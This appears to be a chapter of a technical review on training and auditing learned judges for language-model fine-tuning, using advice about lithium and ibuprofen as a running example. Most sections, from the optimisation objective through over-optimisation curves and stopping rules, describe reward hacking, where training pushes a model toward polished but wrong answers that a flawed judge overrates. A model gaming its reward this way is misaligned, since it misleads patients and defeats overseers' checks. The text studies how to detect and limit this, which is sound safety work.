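*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why, in practice, training a judge first usually works better than training the writing model directly on the same ratings. This is puzzling because a judge can't contain more information about the raters' preferences than the ratings do, so the extra step should not help.

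The researchers compared the two methods on summarising Reddit posts. In the direct method, a model learned from the summaries that raters had preferred and rejected. In the other, the researchers trained a judge on the same ratings, had the model write 25 summaries of each post, and trained the model on the summaries the judge rated highest and lowest. Both methods used the same training algorithm and the same starting model. GPT-4o graded the results and rated the method with a judge higher in all three repetitions.

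Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of posts barely helped, so more practice alone was not the explanation. The explanation with the least evidence against it was a gap between generation and verification. Recognising a good summary may take a simpler rule than writing one, and a network can learn a simpler rule from fewer ratings. Supporting this, judges much smaller than the writing model picked the best of several summaries about as well as judges the same size as the model, and much larger judges did no better.

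The result may not carry over to health advice, because a judge of summaries can compare each one with the original post, while a judge of advice on lithium has no such text. It can recognise the right warning only if a rubric supplies the fact or its parameters connect the two drugs. So the second route matters more for questions of fact.

Judges inherit a good deal from pretraining. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading open-weight judges and found significant differences in the values their scores reflected, which they traced to the language models the judges had started from. Judges could also inherit medical knowledge this way, but they would not necessarily use it.

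Suppose lay raters compare answers about colds and sunburn, which they can assess well. Their choices fit two rules, "prefer the medically correct answer" and "prefer the answer that an ordinary person would believe". These rules agree on every pair in the training data but favor different answers about lithium. The judge learns the rule whose distinction is easier for training to find in φ. If the base model has a shared representation of the facts, as in the truth-plus-noise picture, the judge may well learn the first rule. If it has no such representation, more ratings about sunburn won't help the judge learn that rule.

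Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, gives a mathematical version of this idea for judges that apply written principles. A model that trains on its own verdicts receives no new information, yet it often improves. Young's explanation, the latent value hypothesis, is that pretraining stores human values as directions in the space of φ and that the model makes little use of them when it writes. Let v* be the direction that tracks how safe an answer really is, w the direction that determines what the model tends to write, and v_c the direction that the written principles activate in the judge. Training then changes w to

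w + λv_c,

where λ is larger when training lets the model move further from its starting point. In the simplest case, a small step of this kind makes answers safer if, and only if, v_c points at least partly the same way as v*.

In Young's toy example, v* is (1, 0) and w is (0.1, 0.995), so what the model writes is almost unrelated to safety. The principles activate (0.95, 0.31). With λ = 1, the sum is (1.05, 1.305), which has an agreement of 0.63 with v* after it is scaled back to length 1, compared with 0.1 for w. If the principles activated (−0.8, 0.6) instead, the agreement would fall to −0.40 and the model would favour unsafe answers. Young thinks that harmless-sounding principles such as "authenticity" or "not being preachy" might have this effect.

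The theory also implies that no wording of the principles can recover what φ does not contain. But it concerns values rather than medical facts, and it assumes that well-chosen principles activate a direction close to v*. An evaluator needs to find out whether that assumption holds for the lithium question.

### When the raters are wrong

If 70% of raters prefer the mistaken reassurance about lithium, the loss is lowest when the judge scores it ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points, higher than the warning. The judge might still rank the pair correctly if most of its other training favours accuracy, but these ratings push it towards preferring the reassurance.

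Cotra proposed sandwiching to test whether supervision can overcome this. Bowman and colleagues ran an early version at Anthropic, published in 2022 as *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Non-experts answered difficult questions with the help of an unreliable chat model, and the researchers used expert knowledge only to mark the results. The participants did better with the model than either they or the model did alone. But they were answering questions rather than rating answers, and nobody trained a judge on their work.

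In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested a setup closer to the judge's. They replaced the lay raters with a small language model and trained a much larger one on its labels, mistakes included. They again measured the share of the performance gap recovered, here between the small model and a large one trained on correct labels. The large models usually outperformed their supervisors, but they recovered much less of the gap when the task was to predict which answer people prefer, as a learned judge must. A large model may also avoid copying a small model's mistakes more easily than people's, because the misconceptions people share are common in the pretraining text.

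### Labels from the model itself

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) later dropped the weak supervisor and trained base models on labels that the models themselves had produced. If this works as well as training on correct labels, then the model learned little that was new from the labels, and they mainly determined which of its existing concepts it used.

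Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for a set of labels that fit together. The task might be to mark each of 2,560 claims as true or false. The program first gives random labels to about eight claims. Then it repeats these steps:

1. It picks another claim and gives it the label that the base model finds most probable, given all the other labelled claims.
2. It removes contradictions. For instance, two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be right.
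3. It keeps the new label if the whole set now scores better. Otherwise it usually rejects it, and becomes stricter as the search goes on.

The score for the whole set is

U = α × Σ log P(label | claim, all other labelled claims) − number of contradictions,

where α sets the weight of the first term. That term is high when each label is easy to predict from the others, as it should be if they all express one concept that the model has. The second term is there because giving every claim the same label would also make the labels easy to predict.

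Wen and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3.1 models. They compared it with training on correct labels for the first, second and fourth tasks below, and with training on crowdworkers' ratings for the third. The test labels for the third task were the majority votes of four people.

| Task | Model's own labels | Comparison labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% |
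| Is this claim true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% |

With a carefully written prompt but no examples, the same base models often did no better than guessing on the first three tasks. The ability was latent, and labels that no person had provided were enough to bring it out. The last task most resembles the problem of lay raters. People were right only 60% of the time on it, and prompting the model with their labels did not bring out its full ability.

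The researchers also checked whether the models were insensitive to wrong labels. They added random errors to the correct labels until these were exactly as accurate as the model's own labels. Training examples labelled this way worked substantially worse. So something besides accuracy matters, and it seems to help if even the mistakes fit a concept that the model already has.

The advantage on the third task is harder to interpret. Each crowdworker rating came from one person, while the test used four people, so part of the advantage may come from removing the noise of individual raters. The judge also agreed with the majority in only 68% of pairs.

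In a larger experiment, Wen and colleagues used the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a judge on those labels, and then fine-tuned an assistant against it. They trained a second assistant against a judge built from Anthropic's high-quality human ratings. The two assistants did equally well on average, though the first was better at chat and safety and the second at maths and code. However, the grader was another learned judge, which Anthropic used in production, so this comparison lacks a gold measure.

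The method can find only concepts that are salient to the model. When the researchers defined good poems as those that mentioned the sun, it did no better than chance. That preference is arbitrary, but the method could miss medical correctness in a similar way. In a collection of health answers, the concept that best predicts the labels might be whether an answer sounds like a doctor, and the resulting judge would be coherent but wrong. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), which offers a theory of why such methods work, treats coherence as a way to prefer labels that are simple under the pretrained model. The quality of the result therefore depends on what is simple under that model, so someone still has to compare the judge with experts.

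### An audit before training

That comparison should take place before the judge trains anything, while it is still cheap to replace. A single accuracy figure is not enough. In many older tests, a strong model wrote the better answer and a weak model the worse one, so a judge could do well just by recognising the strong model's style. The audit needs pairs in which the evaluator knows exactly what differs:

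1. **Same content, different style.** One answer is a rewrite of the other, for example with headings, a warmer tone or twice the length. Neither is better, so the evaluator records how often the judge favours the more polished version, and by how many points.
2. **Same style, one factual error.** An editor changes a single thing in a good answer, such as the dose, or deletes the lithium warning, and leaves the rest alone.
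3. **Pairs that only an expert can rank.** Both answers sound sensible to a layperson, but physicians agree on which is better. Laypeople rank the pairs too, without seeing the physicians' choices.

The third set is most informative on pairs where the lay majority and the physicians disagree. A judge that has learned what laypeople believe will get most of those pairs wrong. If it matches the physicians' choices on well over half of them, it has used knowledge that its raters did not supply.

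Combining the first two sets gives the hardest test, in which the wrong answer is also better presented. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built on this principle. GPT-4o wrote a correct and a subtly wrong answer to each question. Each answer came in three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with headings and lists. Comparing every correct version with every wrong one gives nine pairs per question. A pair is easy if the correct answer has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the wrong answer is more elaborate.

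One question was about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition. A judge called URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored a correct one-sentence answer at 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the answer wrong, lowered the score to 4.47. Adding a vague clause to the end of the wrong answer then raised the score to 4.66, a change 19 times as large as the drop caused by the error. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores give the correct answer a 46% chance of being preferred to the longer wrong one.

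Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best average of nearly 40 judges, was right on 89.0% of easy pairs, 74.7% of normal pairs and 46.6% of hard pairs. On hard maths pairs it was right only 28.4% of the time, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The strongest current judges are much better at spotting a planted error than those judges, which are now two years old, but their weaknesses are uneven. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, tested seven prompted judges on 2,092 pairs of answers, some based on medical exam questions. The flawed answer in each pair had one error of a known type: an invented fact, reversed logic, an exaggerated claim or a missing qualification. The researchers also made a polished version of each pair and a version with the flawed answer padded to about twice its length. Most judges scored above 90% on most of these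 measures.

The differences showed up on 245 harder pairs, each of which at least one judge had got wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall accuracy, at 89.7%, but was right on only 59.2% of the pairs where the flawed answer left something out. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with an overall accuracy of 80.5%, did 11 points better on those pairs. Overall accuracy also did not predict sensitivity to omissions on a separate set of 139 hard pairs, chosen without reference to the judges' mistakes. Such omissions matter in health advice because an answer that never mentions lithium levels may contain no false statements.

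Style can also still mislead judges. In the comparison by Li, Miao and colleagues, JEV was 13.5 points less accurate than GPT-6 on RM-Bench pairs whose wrong answer was more elaborate. Every language model they tested was close to chance, yet confident, when assessing long prose without a reference text. Much health advice takes this form, which is a reason to give the judge a rubric or a source to check against.

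Newer benchmarks cover more kinds of style. One benchmark used in *BiasReducer* (2026) tests for seven superficial influences, including an assertive tone, appeals to authority and flattery of the user. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), judges pick the best of four answers, and they score far lower than on its predecessor, particularly for factual accuracy and maths. An evaluator can use these tests to shortlist judges, but the audit should use questions like those the tuned model will be given.

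### A worked example with 200 pairs

Suppose an evaluator has 200 pairs of health answers, each with one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer is better presented in 120 pairs, as is often the case in ordinary data. The two answers are equally well presented in 40 pairs, and the wrong answer is better presented in the other 40. Judge A has about the same accuracy rates as Skywork's judge had on RM-Bench. Judge B is a hypothetical judge whose choices don't depend on style.

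| Type of pair | Pairs | Judge A correct | Judge B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer looks better | 120 | 107 (89%) | 94 (78%) |
| Both look alike | 40 | 30 (75%) | 31 (78%) |
| Wrong answer looks better | 40 | 19 (48%) | 31 (78%) |
| All pairs | 200 | 156 (78%) | 156 (78%) |

The two judges have the same overall accuracy, but when style and correctness conflict, Judge A does no better than chance, while Judge B is as accurate as it is on other pairs. Judge A is riskier to train against because a language model can easily learn to write polished wrong answers, and the third type of pair will then become much more common than it was in the audit.

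With 40 conflicting pairs, the 95% confidence interval for Judge A's 48% runs from about 32% to 63%. A hundred such pairs would narrow the margin to about 10 points either way. The evaluator should therefore create conflicting pairs instead of waiting for them to turn up in ordinary data.

Prompted judges need to be given each pair in both orders, since some favour whichever answer comes first. If a verdict counts only when it is right in both orders, a judge that guesses at random will score 25%, not 50%, and one that always picks the first answer will score zero.

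The labels need checking too. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged 8 of 45 pairs in one part of the original RewardBench as probably mislabelled. In one of them, the longer answer was labelled "better" because GPT-4 had scored it higher, although it got a fact backwards. Physicians should confirm the label on every pair in a health audit, including pairs where an editor planted the error.

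Subtracting points for length can help a judge that fails on conflicting pairs, but the corrected judge undervalues good answers that happen to be detailed. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that existing corrections of this kind raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs but consistently lowered it on the easy ones. A judge that goes by content should do well on all three kinds of pair, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) notes, so the evaluator has to check the easy pairs as well. Instead of penalizing length, it is probably better to add conflicting pairs with physicians' labels to the judge's training data, or to give the judge a rubric that states the missing facts, and then to repeat the audit on new pairs.

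A judge that passes the audit is a reasonable candidate, but high agreement with a gold judge does not predict how training will turn out. Liu, Yao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between judges' accuracy on RM-Bench and the performance of models trained against those judges. The correlation for the original RewardBench was 0.21. With only four judges in the comparison, neither correlation was statistically significant.

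## Optimising against the judge and deciding when to stop

Training makes high-scoring answers more common, including those the judge overrates. The outcome therefore depends on both the judge and how far the developer lets training move the model.

### The usual objective and its optimum

Developers usually want a model that scores well but still resembles the one they started with. In the standard form of this aim, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set out, training looks for the model π that maximises

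average judge score − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the starting model and β is the price of moving away from it. For a question x with possible answers y, the KL divergence is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

The divergence is the average, on a logarithmic scale, of how much more probable the tuned model makes its own answers than the starting model did. Natural logarithms give a result in nats. If the tuned model always gives an answer that the starting model gave 5% of the time, the divergence is ln 20, or 3.0 nats.

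The best possible π has a simple formula. For one question, the objective is

Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))],

where r(y) is the judge score. Since r(y) equals β log e^(r(y)/β), the two terms combine into

−β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β))].

The terms π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, but dividing each by their sum, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

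The objective is then β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the optimum.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat this formula as a Bayesian update in which the starting model gives each answer's prior probability and the judge's score is the evidence. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight.

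The ideal optimum only reweights answers that the starting model could already give, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero whatever its score. For any two answers with scores r₁ and r₂, the odds of the first against the second change by a factor of e^((r₁ − r₂)/β), so a 1-point lead multiplies the odds by 7.4 when β is 0.5.

### Three answers to one question

Suppose the starting model gives three kinds of answer to the question about ibuprofen and lithium. Expert answers contain the warning and make up 5% of the total, and the judge scores them 2. Ordinary answers are vague, make up 90% and score 1. The other 5% are polished but wrong, giving confident reassurance in a neat list, and score 2.5.

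With β at 0.5, the formula multiplies these probabilities by e^4, e^2 and e^5, which gives 2.73, 6.65 and 7.42. Dividing each by their sum, 16.80, gives the new probabilities of 16%, 40% and 44%. The table shows the optimum for other values of β.

| β | Expert | Ordinary | Polished but wrong | Average judge score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5% | 90% | 5% | 1.13 | 0 |
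| 1 | 11% | 71% | 18% | 1.37 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 40% | 44% | 1.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 11% | 4% | 85% | 2.39 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0% | 99% | 2.50 | 3.0 |

At β = 0.5, the same step has both extracted hidden capability and exploited the judge. The model gives the warning three times as often as before, and the dangerous reassurance nine times as often. An evaluator who counts only expert answers will miss the increase in dangerous reassurance and report a success.

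The share of expert answers then falls again as β gets smaller. An answer gains probability while its score is above the current average. Expert answers score 2, so they gain until the average reaches 2, at a β of about 0.42. Below that β, the polished wrong answers displace them too.

If the judge gives the polished wrong answers 0.5 instead of 2.5, the shares at β = 0.5 are 29%, 70% and 1%. Stronger optimisation now helps, and at β = 0.25 about 75% of the answers are expert. With the same starting model and training objective, correcting one score changes the best β from a moderate value to the smallest one available.

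### Best-of-n

Best-of-n optimises against the judge without changing any parameters. The program draws n answers from the starting model and returns the one with the highest judge score. If all the answers have different scores, the probability of returning a particular answer y is

F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n,

where F(y) is the probability that one draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower.

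Researchers long gave the KL divergence of this procedure as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.2 nats for n = 64. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is only an upper bound. In their example, a model has two equally probable outputs, so the procedure can at most return the better one every time, and the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice in n samples, as with long answers and moderate n.

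The bound is useful because it limits how far best-of-n can move the distribution, but a small movement can still do harm. For the three kinds of answer above, with the polished wrong ones scored 2.5, best-of-n gives these results:

| n | At least one expert answer among the samples | Expert answer returned | Polished wrong answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 19% | 16% | 19% |
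| 16 | 56% | 25% | 56% |
| 64 | 96% | 4% | 96% |

The program returns an expert answer only if it samples one and the judge ranks it above all the others. With 64 samples, it nearly always samples an expert answer, but the judge nearly always ranks a polished wrong answer higher. The best n for this judge is 13, which returns an expert answer 26% of the time. If the judge scored the wrong answers 0.5, best-of-64 would return an expert answer 96% of the time. So pass@64 can't predict the quality of the answers a judge selects.

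A high win rate according to the judge is equally uninformative. Beirami and colleagues show that the judge prefers the best-of-n answer to a single fresh draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time, and exactly that often when there are no ties. For n = 64, that is 98.5%, even if the judge scores answers at random.

### One round of policy-gradient training

Best-of-n has to draw n answers every time a user asks something. Reinforcement learning pays the cost once, by changing the model's parameters so that a single draw is likely to score well. Two common algorithms are proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). "Policy" is the field's word for the model under training. A typical round has four steps:

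1. The current model writes one or more answers to each question in a batch.
2. The judge scores every answer. If the developer uses a KL penalty, the program also compares the answer's probability under the current model with its probability under the starting model, and charges for the difference.
3. The program compares each score with a baseline. The result, called the advantage, is positive for answers that did better than expected.
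4. The program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable, and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable.

The updated model then writes the answers for the next round.

PPO and GRPO differ mainly in the baseline. PPO trains an additional network to predict the score that an unfinished answer will eventually get. Instead of training a network, GRPO has the model write a group of answers to the same question and uses their average score as the baseline. The usual version also divides each score's difference from that average by the group's standard deviation.

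Suppose a group of eight answers to the lithium question contains six ordinary answers that score 1, one expert answer that scores 2, and one polished wrong answer that scores 2.5. The average is 1.31 and the standard deviation is 0.56, so the advantages are −0.56 for each ordinary answer, +1.24 for the expert one and +2.14 for the wrong one. Training therefore reinforces both unusual answers, and the wrong one more strongly. However, 43% of groups of eight would contain only ordinary answers. The model would learn nothing from these groups because all their answers score the same.

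Both algorithms limit the size of each update. If a token had a probability of 10% when the model wrote the answer, a typical setting removes any incentive to raise it above 12% before the model writes new answers. The limit is relative to a recent version of the model, so over hundreds of rounds the model can still move a long way from its starting point. The limit therefore doesn't replace a KL penalty or a stopping rule.

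### Where real training departs from the ideal

The formula for the ideal optimum solves for each question separately, but a real network answers all questions with the same parameters. An update that favours neat lists in answers about sunburn will probably make them more common in answers about lithium too, whether or not they help there. Sharing parameters can also be beneficial. If training reinforces checking for drug interactions on questions about common medicines, the model may also check combinations that no training question mentioned.

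The claim that optimisation only reweights existing answers also rules out hardly any answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that an ordinary language model gives a positive probability to every allowed text of finite length. The practical limit is how easily a procedure can find a given answer. If the starting model gives a particular answer once in a million attempts, best-of-n needs about 690,000 samples for an even chance of seeing it. Under the ideal formula with β = 0.5, that answer would have to score about 7 points more than all the others to reach a probability of one half.

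Each round of training samples from the current model, so training over many rounds may gradually reach an answer that the starting model would not have produced. It can also gradually lead the model to an exploit that no sample from the starting model would have revealed. Whether this process adds abilities that were out of the base model's reach has to be tested separately.

Finally, many training runs use a very small β or none. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the answer with the highest judge score. In practice, a run without a penalty never reaches this optimum, but only the optimiser's settings and the length of the run prevent it.

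### The over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as optimisation continues. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a judge with 6 billion parameters, called the gold judge, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller judges, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models against a smaller judge and recorded the gold judge's scores for the resulting answers.

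The small judge's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score, relative to the starting model's, closely followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and judge. This β is not the KL weight from the training objective. In these experiments, the KL weight was zero in all the reinforcement learning runs except those that tested its effect.

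For best-of-n, the gold score peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), or a KL divergence of α²/(4β²). The peak score is α²/(4β), and the score returns to its starting value when the KL divergence is four times as large.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. It is zero at d = e^(α/β − 1), so the divergence at the peak is e^(2(α/β − 1)) and the gold score is β e^(α/β − 1). The gain falls back to zero when the divergence reaches e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak.

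With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at 4 nats, or about 147 samples. If the true β is 10% lower, the peak moves to 4.9 nats. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the same 10% drop in β moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 11.5. A small error in the fit can therefore put the predicted stopping point for reinforcement learning far from the real one.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then used it to accurately predict the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They are less sure of their reinforcement learning formula near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

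Judges allowed more useful optimisation when they were larger or trained on more data, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Larger fine-tuned models did not over-optimise sooner. The gold scores of the 1.2-billion and 6-billion-parameter models peaked at almost the same divergence, and the larger model gained less because it started with a higher score.

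Reinforcement learning needed far more nats of divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it, so a limit of 10 nats means something different for each method. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the small judge's score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak there.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) later fitted the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train a model directly on ratings, without a separate judge. The gold measure was the win rate according to GPT-4. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the peak and decline are better established than the logarithm in the formula.

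Gao's results leave out the raters' own mistakes. The gold judge stood in for the raters, so the gap between its score and the small judge's score shows how badly the small judge copies them. A judge that perfectly copied mistaken raters would show no gap.

### When an imperfect judge causes a decline

Errors in the judge do not always make the gold measure fall. Wahi gives the simplest example, a judge that adds the same number of points to every answer. Its scores are wrong, but it ranks all the answers correctly, so stronger optimisation cannot do systematic harm.

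Random noise can be harmless in the same sense. Suppose the judge score equals the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gain in quality is then the gain in judge score multiplied by

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If the gold measure and the judge's error have equal variance, an answer that the judge scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. Optimisation then raises the gold measure by half as much as the judge score, but never lowers it. Gao and colleagues think the decline in their experiments came mainly from answers unlike those in the judge's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout that data, the judge will keep rewarding length after extra text stops helping.

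*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies best-of-n and related ways of selecting among samples. Its abstract calls the rise and fall of the gold measure "inevitable", but its detailed results also allow the measure to rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise.

The three-answer example can produce all of them under the ideal formula:

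- If the judge scores the polished wrong answers 0.5, the average quality rises throughout.
- If it scores them 2.5, and they are no worse for the patient than ordinary answers, quality rises and then falls with the share of expert answers.
- If it scores them 2.5, and each one does as much harm as an expert answer does good, quality falls from the start, because the wrong answers always gain more than the expert ones.
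- If expert answers score highest at 2.5 but make up only 1%, while equally harmful wrong answers score 2 and make up 10%, quality first falls and later rises. The wrong answers gain most at first, and the expert ones overtake them when β is small enough.

In all four cases, the average quality under the ideal optimum rises as β decreases if quality and judge score have a positive covariance among the answers the model currently gives, and falls if the covariance is negative. Khalaf and colleagues use the same condition to find the best setting for soft best-of-n, which usually, but not always, picks high-scoring samples. The rule implies that an audit can go out of date, because a judge that ranks the starting model's answers well may rank the tuned model's answers badly. An evaluator should therefore repeat the audit on answers from partway through the run.

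Khalaf and colleagues also tested small trained judges, using a larger judge as the gold measure. In some runs, quality peaked and then fell. If a judge is always at odds with the gold measure, it is best to leave the starting model unchanged.

### A KL budget

The simplest stopping rule is to end training when the KL divergence reaches a fixed limit. It needs no expert grading, and it adds almost no computation because the program can estimate the divergence from the probabilities it already computes.

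The difficulty is choosing the limit. A previous run with the same method and a similar judge is the best guide. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how the limit should depend on the amount of rating data. In their simplified model, the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the judge learns from M comparisons. The gain in quality can then be no larger than

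σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL budget and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise this ceiling, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify better answers. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ignoring p, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would double the budget, and raise the achievable gain by only about 41%.

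To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained judges on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter judge. For the smallest judges, the best gold score that best-of-n could reach followed the square root of log M almost perfectly (R² = 0.992), while a straight line in M fitted poorly (0.571). The plain logarithm fitted nearly as well (0.990), so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root specifically. They tested best-of-n and a direct reweighting of samples, but did not train any models against the judges. Since p is unknown in practice, their result can be used to adjust a budget that already works, but not to choose the first one.

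A budget also gives little protection against exploits that are already common. In the three-answer example, a budget of 1 nat allows the outcome where 44% of the answers are polished and wrong. Raising an answer's probability from p to 1 takes log(1/p) nats, so a budget is much better at preventing exploits that the starting model almost never produces.

Adding a KL penalty to the objective may achieve little more than stopping early. In Gao's experiments, a model trained with the penalty scored higher with the small judge than one that had moved equally far from the starting model without it, but its gold score was not measurably better. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) draws the same practical conclusion, but Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to the training settings.

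### Periodic gold measurement

The most direct rule is to save the model at regular intervals, have experts grade a sample of each version's answers, and keep the version that does best. This rule tracks actual quality, even where all the judges make the same error.

Detecting a small decline between versions takes many expert checks. Suppose physicians check two successive versions' answers to the same 200 questions. The later version does better on 10 questions and worse on 20, a drop of 5 percentage points. The standard error is about 2.7 points, so the drop is barely enough to distinguish a decline from chance. A rule that stops at the first drop would end many healthy runs. It is better to wait for a decline across several versions and then go back to an earlier version. The chosen version also needs a final test on new questions.

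*EvalStop* (2026) automates such a rule for companies that run many training jobs at once. In a simulated mix of healthy runs and runs with reward hacking, 98% of the runs it flagged were over-optimising, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of the healthy ones. It cut wasted computation by 22% on workloads with many such jobs. Stopping every run at a fixed point produced far too many false alarms, and waiting for the training loss to level off missed many more bad runs. EvalStop has not yet shown the same accuracy on records of real training.

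Best-of-n sampling can be used to test the judge before any training, and it takes little compute. The evaluator draws one large set of answers from the starting model and gets judge and gold scores for each. The expected gold score for every smaller n can be calculated from these scores. Khalaf and colleagues' method HedgeTune uses data of this kind to find the n at which quality peaks. If quality already falls at n = 8, the judge is not ready for reinforcement learning. A good result is less conclusive, because training can produce exploits too rare to appear in the samples.

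### Disagreement among judges

A developer can also train several judges on the same ratings, starting each from different random values. The judges should agree where the ratings are enough to determine a score, but they may extrapolate differently on unfamiliar answers. Growing disagreement during training is therefore a warning sign that the model's answers are no longer like those that were rated.

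The training signal can take this into account, for instance by using the lowest of the judges' scores, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested both in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). With best-of-n, neither method showed any over-optimisation, while the plain average did when 25% of the training labels were wrong. With PPO, both methods reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty.

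Suppose three judges give the polished wrong answer about lithium 2.5, 2.4 and 0.5, and the expert answer 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9. Ranking the answers by their lowest scores puts the expert answer first, with 1.9 against 0.5. But if all the judges were trained on ratings from people who like reassurance, they might give the wrong answer 2.5, 2.4 and 2.6. Its lowest score, 2.4, is higher than all of the expert answer's scores, and the agreement makes the judges look reliable.

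Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, observed this problem in practice. Groups of judges worked better than single judges, and they worked better still when the judges came from separate pretraining runs instead of sharing one pretrained model. Some forms of reward hacking persisted even then, because all the judges made similar errors. The arithmetic of averages shows why. If each of k judges has an error variance of s², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

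s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

With a correlation of 0.8 between judges, averaging five of them removes only 16% of the variance, and no number of judges can remove more than 20%. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also reports a negative result for selecting examples by disagreement, though from only three training seeds.

A second judge that isn't used to train the model can provide another warning. Eisenstein and colleagues found that optimising against one judge may not raise the score from a different judge trained on the same data. If the training judge's score keeps rising while the second judge's score levels off, the model is probably learning something specific to the training judge. The second judge should be built on a different base model and, if possible, trained on ratings from different people.

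Automatic detectors of reward hacking use a similar idea. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), stopping training when such a detector flagged reward hacking gave better results with Llama 2 7B than using a standard judge with a KL penalty. However, GPT-4 both graded the answers and identified reward hacking in the study, so expert grading would be a stronger test.

For health advice, these signals work best together. A KL budget can cap the run, and extra expert grading can be paid for when the judges disagree or the second judge's scores stop improving. The decision to keep a version of the model should be based on the gold measure.

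If the gold measure peaks too early to be useful, the developer can improve the judge and continue. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a run of total distance d into k equal stages, with a new judge trained on fresh ratings for each stage, would add βd log k to the final gold score, where β is again the fitted constant. The estimate assumes the constants stay the same at every stage and the distances add up. For the lithium question, at least some of the fresh ratings should come from physicians or pharmacists.

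## Testing whether the gain is only style

Expert graders also respond to presentation, so even the version of the model that does best on the gold measure may lead partly because of its style. An evaluator can estimate how much of the lead comes from style by adjusting existing ratings for length and other features. Rewriting all the answers in one style, or using questions with known answers, takes more work but gives stronger evidence.

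### What counts as style

As a working rule, a feature such as length, headings or warmth counts as style if an editor could change it without changing what the answer claims or recommends. Moving the lithium warning into a bulleted list or opening with sympathy for the patient's headache changes only the style, but deleting the warning changes the content.

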